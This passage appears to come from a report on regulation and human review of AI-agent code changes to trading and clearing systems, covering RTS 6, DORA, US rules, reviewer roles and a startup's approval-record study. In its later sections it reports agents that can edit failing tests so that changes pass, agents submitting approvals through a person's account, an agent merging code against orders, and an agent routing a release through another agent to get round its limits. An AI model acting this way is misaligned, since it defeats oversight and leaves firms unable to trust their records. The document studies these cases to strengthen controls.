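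Other changes are harmless separately but cause a fault when combined, with no gradual drift beforehand. Suppose a router resends an order if the exchange has not confirmed it within 200 milliseconds. On Monday an agent cuts the wait to 50 milliseconds so that the router recovers faster from lost messages. This is harmless because confirmations arrive in a few milliseconds. On Thursday another agent saves computing power by passing confirmations to the router in batches every 100 milliseconds, which would also have been harmless with the old wait. With both changes in place, about half of the confirmations arrive too late, and the router sends those orders twice.

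Each of these edits could be a single line. A firm that judges materiality by the number of lines would treat neither as material, but both would be material under ESMA's definition because each may alter how the system behaves. Classifying them as material is still not enough if a different person reviews each one alone, because someone has to review the full set of changes that will run together.

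Ordinary engineering practice makes material changes harder to identify. Good teams split their work into small pull requests because reviewers read small ones more carefully, and an AI agent may split its work the same way. Ten pull requests that each look minor can then add up to one material change. Firms should keep pull requests small but assess materiality for the whole piece of work, and again for everything in a release.

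### The EU rule that covers every change

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied in the EU since January 2025. It covers most financial firms, including banks, investment firms, exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories, which run settlement systems. Article 17 of Regulation 2024/1774, which supplements DORA with more detailed rules, sets the requirements for managing changes to technology.

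Article 17 applies to "all changes" to software, with no materiality threshold. An EU broker that labels an agent's edit as minor may escape some of the RTS 6 duties, but not this one. Its procedures must include:

- a check that the change meets the firm's security requirements, and an assessment of its effect on existing security measures;
- independence between the functions that approve changes and the functions that request and carry them out;
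- clear roles for planning, testing and quality assurance;
- a description of the change's purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome;
- a plan for abandoning the change or recovering from it if it fails;
- safeguards for emergency changes, and a procedure for assessing and approving those changes afterwards.

A recital, which Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024) prints beside the article, explains the independence requirement. Changes of any scale carry risk, and separating the approvers from those who request and make changes prevents conflicts of interest and keeps the evaluation objective.

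Article 17 fills the gap that RTS 6 leaves. If the team that maintains an order router runs the agent that finds a fault and writes the fix, that team has both requested and made the change, so another function must approve it. But Article 17 refers to "functions" where RTS 6 refers to a "person", and it does not require a human to review each change. RTS 6 already requires an EU investment firm to have a designated person review material changes to its trading algorithms. It does not cover clearing houses, so any such requirement for them would have to come from another rule.

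Article 16 of the same regulation requires firms to review the source code of their own software before it goes into production, using both static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. The article also applies, in proportion to the risk, to systems that staff outside the technology department build. In an EU firm, that would include tools like those that traders at Goldman Sachs built with AI before the bank restricted them.

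Clearing houses and securities depositories must also test their systems under simulated stress after a significant change, and involve their members or users where appropriate. Regulation Tomorrow reported that a May 2025 correction to the regulation amended Article 22, on incidents, but did not change Article 17. DORA does not bind UK firms in the UK, so they have the RTS 6 duties but not Article 17's explicit rule on independent approval.

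### The American rules

The United States has no close equivalent of RTS 6. It covers the subject in several texts from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. The table gives the three main ones as they stood in 2025.

| Text | Which firms it covers | What it asks of a software change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI (SEC, 2014) | Stock and options exchanges, securities clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and a few others | Test it before it goes live, keep internal controls over changes, and report material changes to the SEC every quarter |
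| Market Access Rule (SEC, 2010) | Brokers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or give customers that access | No specific duty, but the broker's pre-trade risk checks must keep working |
| Regulatory Notice 15-09 (FINRA, 2015) | Brokers that use algorithmic strategies, as guidance | Track new code and material changes, review the test results, and match the approval to the scope of the change |

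Under Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), each exchange or clearing agency writes its own reasonable criteria for which changes are material, so two exchanges could treat the same edit differently. The quarterly report covers material changes from the previous, current and next quarters. This could help the SEC notice a pattern, but only among changes that meet the exchange's own criteria. The regulation does not require the name of the person who approved each change.

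An exchange's systems must also follow its own rulebook, so an AI agent's defect report can have legal consequences. Suppose an agent reports that a closing auction gives leftover shares to the wrong buyer, and the responsible staff conclude that the agent is right. The exchange then has a "systems compliance issue" and must notify the SEC immediately, unless the effect is trivial. The agent's report probably doesn't trigger this duty by itself, since the duty depends on what responsible staff have reason to believe. But an exchange that left such a report unread for a month would still have to explain the delay. If the staff decide instead that the rule should change, the exchange must file the new rule with the SEC and can't make the change just by merging code.

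Regulation SCI covers brokers only if they run a large trading system of their own, regardless of how many orders they handle. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates futures exchanges and their clearing houses, and has its own rules on system safeguards.

A broker can break the Market Access Rule by deploying software carelessly, although the rule does not mention deployment. The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors or duplicates, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC first enforced it in 2013, against Knight Capital, over the firm's faulty software release in 2012. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and criticised it for having no written procedure that required a second technician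 to check the installation.

The SEC's Market Access Rule requires a broker to keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control". An agent that only proposes edits to the risk check fits this requirement easily. Letting an outside supplier's agent change the limits by itself would be much harder to defend.

FINRA's notice recommends practices without creating new duties, and FINRA accepts that not every practice will suit every firm. But brokers have a binding duty to supervise their business, and an examiner could treat a missing change process as evidence of weak supervision.

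### What supervisors said in 2026

Supervisors spoke often about AI in 2026, but mainly about AI that trades, serves customers or finds security flaws, and much less about AI that writes a firm's code.

The UK authorities came closest when they addressed security flaws, which usually take a software change to fix. In a joint statement in May on the most capable AI models, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury called on firms to find, rank and repair these flaws faster and in larger numbers, "including through automation where appropriate", while limiting the operational risk of doing so. In September, the FCA published what firms had told it about using these models for cyber security. Experts had discounted many of the models' findings, but the genuine flaws that remained put considerable pressure on engineers and change management. Firms said they still relied on specialists to validate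 findings, and some required human approval for higher-risk actions.

Both documents state that they create no new rules. The authorities want UK firms to make repairs faster, but RTS 6 still requires a designated person to review each material change to a trading system before it is made. The FCA asks firms to consider whether their emergency change controls and patch testing could cope with a faster pace, but it does not suggest that firms may skip them for AI-written patches.

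The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November. It concerns products that borrow, pay or invest on a consumer's behalf, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). It therefore has little bearing on code changes.

In the EU, ESMA's briefing recommends that firms and supervisors take account of AI in the yearly self-assessment that RTS 6 requires, and says firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This advice concerns AI inside the algorithms. The European Central Bank has focused on attackers who use AI, and asked the banks it supervises for action plans by 31 October, according to Deloitte's *AI-enabled cyber threats are no longer a future concern*.

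In June, The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that American bank regulators had questioned lenders about governance, suppliers and their AI tools' access to data, and had emphasised human oversight and kill switches. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, pointed to existing risk frameworks. According to Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), federal guidance had not set rules for banks' use of AI. Bank regulators' views do not directly govern an exchange or an independent broker. For brokers, FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, listed AI agents acting without human validation and approval among the risks to consider.

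### Can an AI be "the person that has made the change"?

RTS 6 requires a firm to keep a record that lets it determine "the person that has made the change". For the holiday fix, that person is hard to identify. One employee set the agent to work three months before the fix and has not thought about it since. The agent found the fault overnight, wrote the code and opened the pull request. A different employee, an engineer, read the code and merged it the next morning.

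In law, a person is normally a human being or an organisation with legal personality, and an AI agent is neither. On this reading, a record that names only the agent is incomplete. DORA's detailed rules give this view weak support. Article 20 of Regulation 2024/1774 requires firms to identify the "natural persons and systems" that access their information, which suggests that EU drafters mention systems separately when they mean to include them. However, that regulation came seven years after RTS 6 and deals with access, not authorship.

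If the agent doesn't count as the person who made the change, someone else must. One option is to treat the agent as a tool, like a compiler, and name whoever used it. That works well when a developer asks for a fix and checks the result, but not for the overnight fix, because the employee who set up the agent knows nothing about the change and the engineer who merged it acted more like a reviewer than an author. Naming the engineer as the maker also creates a problem under DORA if the same engineer wants to approve the change.

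Because "person" can include a company, a lawyer could also enter the broker or the AI supplier as the maker of the change, but the record would then be almost useless. An investigator who wants to know why the algorithm misread a holiday calendar needs someone to question, and already knows the name of the firm under investigation.

The best argument for naming the agent in the record is that if a code change goes wrong, the firm needs to know which agent and model version wrote it so that it can check the agent's other changes for the same mistake. A record with only the engineer's name would lack this information. But the agent's name cannot replace a human's, because an agent cannot answer to a regulator or lose its job.

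No authority appears to have ruled on who counts as the maker of an AI-proposed change. ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it specifically addresses AI, and its briefing does not discuss that question. Until an authority rules, a firm can avoid most of the risk by recording both a human who accepts responsibility as the change's maker and the agent with its model version. The human should accept that role before the merge, because picking someone after an incident would look like scapegoating.

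In the United States, FINRA requires the person "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares to register as a securities trader, which normally means passing an exam. If an AI agent writes a significant modification, the broker still has to decide which registered human is primarily responsible for it.

Articles 5(2) and 11(1) of RTS 6 call for the approver to be a person designated by senior management, and the text gives a firm little basis for designating software instead.

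## Which experts should review, and what makes them independent

RTS 6 requires a trading firm to designate a person to review material changes, but one person rarely knows enough to judge a whole change. The word "reviewer" often covers four different roles.

For example, a broker's risk check might stop a client from buying more than $10m of shares in a day. It counts waiting orders as well as completed trades, and clients complain that orders they later cancel use up their limit. An agent proposes counting only completed trades.

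An engineer can review the code to confirm that the new total is right when two trades complete at the same instant, that it survives a restart, and that the check is still fast enough. The code could pass all of this and still be dangerous in ways the engineer misses, because they may not know how clients use the system.

A market expert, such as an experienced trader or someone who runs trading operations, can judge how the check behaves. They would know that clients leave large orders for the closing auction, where the orders all trade at once. Under the new check, a client could enter three $6m orders, because nothing has traded yet, and end the day with $18m of shares. The old check would have blocked the second order. But they probably wouldn't notice if a restart reset the running total to zero.

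A risk or compliance officer can judge whether the client could pay for $18m of shares, what the broker would lose if the client couldn't, and whether the new check still satisfies the Market Access Rule. However, they rely on the engineer and the market expert to tell them what the software will do.

The manager decides whether fewer complaints justify accepting the remaining risk, and can postpone the release or pay for more testing. Managers don't find faults by signing off, but someone with authority has to settle any disagreements between reviewers and answer for the result.

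In a small firm, one person may hold two of these roles. The firm should still know which roles each signature covers. If only an engineer approved the new risk check, nobody has considered the auction. UK supervisors have advised firms to use both technical and business experts.

### Which changes need which reviewers

The table combines the rules and evidence and is not a published standard. The engineer in each row is someone other than the author.

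| Change | Engineer | Market expert | Risk or compliance officer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Matching rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-trade limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the limit gets looser |
| Settlement calculation | Yes | Yes, from settlement operations | If it affects client assets or official reports | Yes |
| Security patch | Yes, with a security specialist | If behaviour or timing changes | If it touches a risk control | Yes |
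| Tests or approval gates | Yes, from another team | If the expected results change | If the gate enforces a legal or risk control | If the gate gets weaker |

A change to log text needs review only by an engineer, because it normally affects only the messages that staff read. The engineer should check that no other program reads those messages, since changing "rejected" to "refused" could stop an alarm that searches for the old word from going off. In the EU, DORA requires someone from an independent function to approve even this change.

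A matching rule decides which trader gets the trade, so all four roles should review any change to it. The market expert checks that the engine follows the rulebook, and compliance checks whether the exchange must file a rule change before it releases the code.

Traders gain from looser pre-trade limits, so the risk officer should work outside the trading desk. Tighter limits can also do harm, for instance by blocking an order that a client needs to reduce a losing position. The market expert should therefore review both kinds of change, but a manager needs to accept extra risk only when a change loosens a limit.

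Settlement calculations depend on conventions that the code may not explain. One day's interest on $100m at 5% is $13,889 if the year is counted as 360 days and $13,699 if it is counted as 365. Dollar loans usually use 360 and sterling loans 365. Both versions look correct to an engineer, but settlement staff would know which one applies. A manager should be the one to accept the risk, because a wrong payment can be hard to recover.

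A security specialist can judge whether a security patch fixes the vulnerability, and an engineer who knows the system can judge whether the patch slows the matching engine or breaks something else. The manager has to weigh the danger of releasing it too early against the danger of waiting.

Tests and gates need care because anyone who can weaken them can get around the requirements in the other rows. If an agent's change fails a test, the agent can edit the test so that the change passes. Even an honest agent may write a poor test if it has already seen the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests a model wrote after seeing faulty code detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently.

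### Three kinds of independence

An independent reviewer is, at minimum, someone other than the engineer who asked the agent for the change. Engineers who review fixes they requested can check that the agent did what they asked, but are badly placed to notice that they asked for the wrong thing. Self-review is common in public code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) reported in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Firms may struggle to measure how often this happens internally, because agents often act through people's accounts.

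A separate reporting line protects the reviewer from pressure to approve. Two engineers who share a manager and a deadline both have a reason to approve a change in time to meet it, even though they are different people. DORA's rule on independent approval is meant to prevent this.

Reviewers' mistakes should also have different causes. If an engineer and a compliance officer from separate departments both rely on the same outdated circular, they will probably approve the same mistake. One of them should start from something else, such as the rulebook itself or a calculation done by hand.

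A reviewer can have expertise without independence, or independence without expertise. A risk officer who knows nothing about settlement may be free from pressure and still find no faults, while a colleague at the next desk may find most of them but give way when the manager insists on releasing the change.

### Whether a second AI model counts

A second AI model adds no human reviewer and usually no separate reporting line, because the same team chooses and configures both agents. The argument for counting it as an independent reviewer is that its errors may have different sources, so it matters how often models make the same mistakes.

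Adding an independent reviewer could greatly reduce the number of missed bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer listed the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, so it missed about 28%. If a second reviewer also missed 28%, the pair would miss about 8% if their misses were independent, but still 28% if they missed exactly the same bugs.

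Different AI models make partly correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

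Answering legal questions is more like reading a rulebook. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

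Different models also write the same bugs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran the 48 versions that passed an initial test on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Agents from different companies made the same geometry mistake. They drew the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, and the two can differ.

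The experiment repeated a 1986 study in which programs by 27 programmers also failed together more often than chance would predict, so a human reviewer's errors are not fully independent of the author's either. People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, and cited 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

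A second model can still help even if it shares some errors with the first. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found that voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when the programs came from a single model. Many of their twelve models were small or old, but the advantage of mixing models probably still holds.

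Those experiments tested code writing. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested review by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. The pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so it may have found more errors because the outside model was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Starting a fresh session with the original model made no significant difference, and a weaker outside model was no better than the original.

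A second model that is allowed to rewrite code can even make it worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex running GPT-5.5. Claude's review raised the share of Codex's programs that passed the tests from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Codex's review lowered Claude's share from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it repaired three programs and broke 13. The reviewers could not run the code, which makes such mistakes more likely, but letting an AI reviewer object to code is still safer than letting it edit the code.

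It is also unsafe to rely on an AI reviewer as the only barrier. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three recent Claude models to review 90 changes that had passed their original tests. At every effort setting, each model accepted at least 45% of the 55 changes that failed stricter tests. For 32 of those 55, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, so it is debatable whether some of the acceptances were wrong.

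Unclear requirements are a bigger problem for a market system than the choice of model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. Yang and colleagues found that scores fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the wider project. A matching engine is private code too, and much of what it must do is set out in rulebooks and circulars.

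A second model is therefore worth running, preferably a strong one from another company that has been given the relevant rule. But it should not replace any of the people in the table, because it makes too many of the same errors as the model that wrote the change and cannot accept a risk on the firm's behalf.

### A person who reads only the AI's summary

AI summaries are already part of ordinary review. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google Cloud team whose pull requests all include an AI-written guide to what changes, what could break and how risky the change is. The guides help reviewers find the important parts of a large change.

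Someone who reads only the guide has the same sources of error as the AI that wrote it, even if they are not the author and have a different manager. For the broker's risk check, a summary might correctly state that the limit now reflects what clients have actually bought and that all tests pass, but omit the closing auction. The summarising AI may also repeat the author's mistake, since Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions of a change.

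A summary can mislead even an expert who also reads the code. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

A summary is enough for the manager, provided that the other reviewers have examined the change itself. The engineer has to read the code. The market expert doesn't, but does need some evidence that the AI did not select. For example, the expert could write down, before seeing the summary, what should happen to three $6m orders, and then ask for the result from a test system. That might take ten minutes, and it would expose the fault.

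### Senior sign-off and the Amazon dispute

Many firms first respond to faulty AI-assisted changes by asking for a more senior reviewer. Amazon reportedly planned this in March 2026, after a series of outages on its retail website. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell had told staff of plans to require junior and mid-level engineers to get sign-off from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

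Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its process in some way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described these as temporary practices covering about 335 systems. This friction may not have included senior sign-off, so the reports don't prove that the disputed rule took effect. They also give no figures on whether the measures reduced outages.

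The case for senior reviewers is that they remember past incidents, know which odd-looking code is deliberate and find it easier to refuse a release. In Amazon's wiki incident, someone who knew that the page was out of date could have stopped the mistake. A rule that covers only AI-written code would not have applied, because the AI gave advice and a person acted on it. Seniority helps only if it comes with the right knowledge, and twenty years in share trading doesn't qualify someone to review options settlement.

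Relying on senior reviewers can create a bottleneck. If twelve engineers with agents each produce five changes a day, and two senior reviewers split them at 20 minutes per change, each reviewer needs ten hours a day. They will either delay releases or start approving changes without reading them. Boonstra saw developers on the Google team begin to click "Approve" by reflex when faced with a constant stream of small requests.

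The usual remedy is to save senior reviewers for the changes that need them. If ten of the 60 daily changes affect orders, money or controls, two reviewers can split them, spend 40 minutes on each, and finish in under three and a half hours. Agarwal and colleagues analysed blog posts and online discussions by software practitioners and found arguments that requiring sign-off only for material changes speeds up the rest, while requiring it for everything causes delay. The researchers put these opinions forward for others to test. The approach also depends on somebody sorting the changes correctly, and whoever wrote a change should not be the only person to sort it.

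### When the expertise is scarce

Sometimes the right reviewer no longer works at the firm. A clearing house may calculate collateral with code from 2004 that adds a small charge to some accounts every December. If the programmers who wrote it have left, the remaining staff may not know whether the charge is a mistake or settles an old dispute with a member.

An agent can quickly explain what the code does, but the reason for the charge may not be in the code. If the agent looks for the reason in old documents, it can repeat the error in Amazon's wiki incident. The firm can ask former staff. It can also run the old and new code on the same past data and have an expert explain every difference. If nobody can explain a difference, it is usually safest to leave that behaviour unchanged until someone can.

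The people who stay may also be losing expertise. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues worried that developers who write less code become worse at reviewing it. They described a loop in which reviewers skim because they have too much to read, learn less about the system, and become less able to review the next change. AI-written code adds to the problem because there may be no human author who can explain why it was written that way.

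This is plausible, but the study collected practitioners' beliefs and did not measure anyone's skill. It also found a mildly reassuring trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. This shows that people are looking at the code, but it doesn't measure how carefully.

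A firm can guard against skill loss by having its experts write some changes themselves and review others before they see the AI's comments. Junior staff can sit in on those reviews so that future reviewers learn the system. This takes time, and the evidence that it works is still mostly testimony. It is probably worth doing anyway for a clearing system that only three people understand, because one of them could resign long before a fourth is trained.

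When software comes from a supplier, the firm may have capable engineers who aren't allowed to see the code. The supplier's engineers then have to review it, and they work for the company that wants to ship the release. The firm can negotiate a right to inspect the most critical parts. It can also ask who reviewed the change, whether an AI wrote it and what the tests found, but it will still depend on the supplier for most of the answers.

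The firm's own market experts then become its main independent check. They can't read the code, but they can write down how the system should handle difficult cases, such as an early market close or a failed delivery, and test each new version on those cases before accepting it. Customers of the same supplier could pool their cases, since one may have met a problem the others have not. If the supplier refuses to explain a change that affects trades or payments, the manager can decline the new version, although that gets harder if the old version has a security hole or the supplier stops supporting it.

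## What a recorded approval shows

When a reviewer approves a change, the code-hosting platform records the approval. GitHub, for example, stores the approving account, the approved revision and the time. The "approved" mark can cover four separate events, although a colleague or auditor who later sees it will probably assume that a person read the change and agreed to it.

| Event | What the platform's record shows |
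|---|---|
| A person examined the change | Nothing certain, since an agent may have written any comments |
| A person decided to accept it | Nothing |
| An account submitted the approval | The account, the revision and the time |
| Software merged the change | The account and the time, but not who gave the order |

An engineer can read a change, decide to approve it and click "Approve", but an agent can also do some or all of these steps. For example, an agent might review a fix to a matching engine, find nothing wrong and submit an approval through an engineer's account while the engineer is at lunch. The platform would record an approval by the engineer, just as it would if the engineer had studied the code for an hour and then told the agent to submit the approval.

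Researchers have also found that the record of a merge or rejection can leave out who made the decision or why. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied 29,585 pull requests from public projects that used AI coding tools. A software account merged 54 of them. A person had reviewed 33 of those first, so the software was probably carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. Someone may have told the software to merge anything that passed its tests, or an agent may have acted alone, and the logs look the same either way. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers could identify the reason for a decision from comments, test results or corrections, but not when someone closed a pull request without explanation.

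### The Bashi AI study

The most detailed evidence comes from *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), which studies the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The firm builds software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines a company's controls. SOC 2 does not require review by two people, but the firm chose to show that someone other than the author had approved each change.

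The engineering team consisted of Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel. Some wrote changes, one coordinated the work and merged it, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The sessions had no accounts of their own, so they mostly acted through Manji's.

Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions. Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests, of which 657 (84%) were associated with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Manji inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from the lead's account, and agents had opened nearly all of that account's pull requests. The transcripts confirmed this for 330 of the 342 that Manji could check.

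The firm fully enforced its approval gate from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, it merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, not counting routine updates by a bot. All 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's and had passed the required tests.

For 192 of those merges, the approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the technical lead's account, and an agent had submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried agent markers. GitHub's record for those 57 shows an engineer proposing a change and the technical lead approving it, although an agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval.

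Manji had personally decided some of these cases and had an agent pass on the approval, but had left others to agents told to look hard for faults. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart. The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts are not proven to be human decisions either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer described having agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings and deciding what to post.

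The study covers one small firm and only two weeks of full enforcement. Its author directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and Bashi AI does not run a market system. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens at a bank or an exchange. But one well-documented case is enough to show that an agent's approval and a person's can leave identical records. Any firm whose agents use people's accounts could have the same problem. A broker with this problem would struggle to show who approved a material change, which RTS 6 requires it to do.

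### Matching the approval to the revision

Manji did not assume that the gate had worked. A script recomputed, from GitHub's records, whether each merge had the evidence that the firm's rule called for:

1. Find the last revision in the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that exact revision, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and nobody may have dismissed it.
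3. Find every run of the required check on the same revision that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails the test.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded, and it must have finished before the merge.

A merge passes only if it has both the approval and the check. The script uses the latest run, so an early success cannot outweigh a later failure. It also retrieves every run, because GitHub returns only the most recent one by default and a rerun could hide an earlier result. Testing all 786 pull requests took about a thousand queries, so a firm could run the script every night.

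Many merges from before the firm fully enforced its rule failed the test. In the first ten weeks, only 103 of 391 merges passed (26%), mostly because nobody but the author had approved the change. During a short transition when the firm made exceptions, 41 of 59 passed. Of the 18 that failed, 14 were approved only after the merge and four were never approved.

The table applies the test to three invented merges of a fix to a matching engine. A and B are revisions of the fix, and B contains a later edit.

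| Case | Approval | Required check | Merge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edited after approval | 10:00, on A | Passed on B at 10:20 | 10:25, B | Fails, because nobody approved B |
| Check finishes late | 10:00, on A | Started on A at 10:02, passed at 10:09 | 10:05, A | Fails, because the check was still running |
| Approval with a condition | 10:00, on A, "if members get two days' notice" | Passed on A at 10:04 | 10:10, A | Passes, although members have had no notice |

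### Code edited after approval

An edit made after approval might correct a spelling mistake or change which trader gets the trade, and the approver has not seen it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could also add dangerous code just before the merge.

Platforms can cancel an approval when the code changes. At Bashi AI, between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. Only 26 of these followed a new edit on top of the approved revision. In 29 cases, someone had updated the proposed code with the latest shared code. In the other 51, the approved revision was no longer in the pull request's history, usually because someone had moved the same work onto a newer starting point. One engineer said that re-approving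 unchanged edits took "close to zero effort". Frequent requests to do so can train people to approve without looking.

GitLab, a rival platform, tries to avoid them. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, the software compares the proposed edits before and after an update and can keep an approval if those edits stay the same. This saves reviewers time, but the code around the edits may have changed. An order router can then start sending orders twice even though the edit is exactly what the reviewer approved, as in the earlier example of the shortened wait and the batched confirmations.

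A merge queue reduces this risk by testing each change together with the latest shared code and any changes ahead of it in the queue, but nobody has approved that combination. Manji's test has a similar gap because it checks the last revision in the pull request, before the merge creates a new one on the main branch. For a market system, the record should therefore also identify the combined revision that the firm tested and intends to release.

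### A check that finishes late

In the table's late-check case, revision A was merged at 10:05, before its tests passed at 10:09. If merging also releases the code, traders used the new matching engine before its tests had finished. The later pass can't justify the decision to merge, but by the evening the record contains both an approval and a passing result, and only the times show that the merge came first.

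A similar sequence occurred at Bashi AI on 14 October. Agents had split one piece of work into eight pull requests, each built on the one below, and an engineer had approved all eight. An agent then merged seven of them into the eighth, one after another, in 58 seconds. Each merge created a new revision of the next pull request down. Six merges therefore relied on approvals of older revisions, and the required checks on the new revisions started eight to eleven minutes after the merges.

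All six checks eventually passed. The merges broke no rule, because they went into working branches that the gate did not cover, and the combined change got a new approval and a new check before it reached the main branch. Even so, GitHub attributes all seven merges to the technical lead. Checking only the combined change is reasonable if the reviewer understands that this approval covers all 1,325 changed lines.

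A firm's own tools can also record a check's result incorrectly. On 1 October, Bashi AI's merge script recorded four changes as having passed, but three had failed the required check and the fourth had no run that started before its merge. The script had read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required check. A change can also meet the requirement without the check succeeding, because GitHub's *About protected branches* lists "skipped" and "neutral" among the results that satisfy it. A firm should decide whether it accepts those results for code that handles orders.

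### An approval "with one precondition"

The conditional approval passes Manji's test because the approval and the check both match the revision. The software counts approvals and ignores any conditions in the text.

On 16 October, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". Each needed a fix for a figure that the product would otherwise accept as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged through the lead's account without the fixes. The engineer later opened another pull request to fix one of the two problems.

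The engineer could have requested changes instead, which blocks the merge until the reviewer is satisfied. That works when code is missing, but two days' notice to an exchange's members needs to happen before the release, not before the merge. The firm should make such a condition part of the release gate and name the person who will confirm it, because a comment in a pull request is easy to miss, especially if an agent merges the change minutes later.

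### Separate identities for agents

If every agent has its own account, the record at least shows which actions came from an agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when GitHub's coding agent opens a pull request, the approval of the person who asked for the work does not count, and someone else must approve it. GitHub can't apply this rule to an agent that uses a developer's account, because the pull request appears to be the developer's own.

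An agent's approval can count even when the agent has a separate identity. On GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Since September 2026, administrators can let GitHub's AI reviewer give approvals that count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. But a rule that requires "one approval" no longer guarantees that a person approved the change. Manji suggests requiring approval from a "code owner", someone responsible for that part of the code, and listing only people as code owners.

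Each identity also needs narrow permissions, because agents don't reliably follow written instructions. In August, a Bashi AI agent merged two pull requests despite orders to do research and take no action. Restricting one agent may not be enough if it can ask another for help. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate incidents but not release fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked a second agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Anthropic now limits what agents can access and do, including which other agents they can reach.

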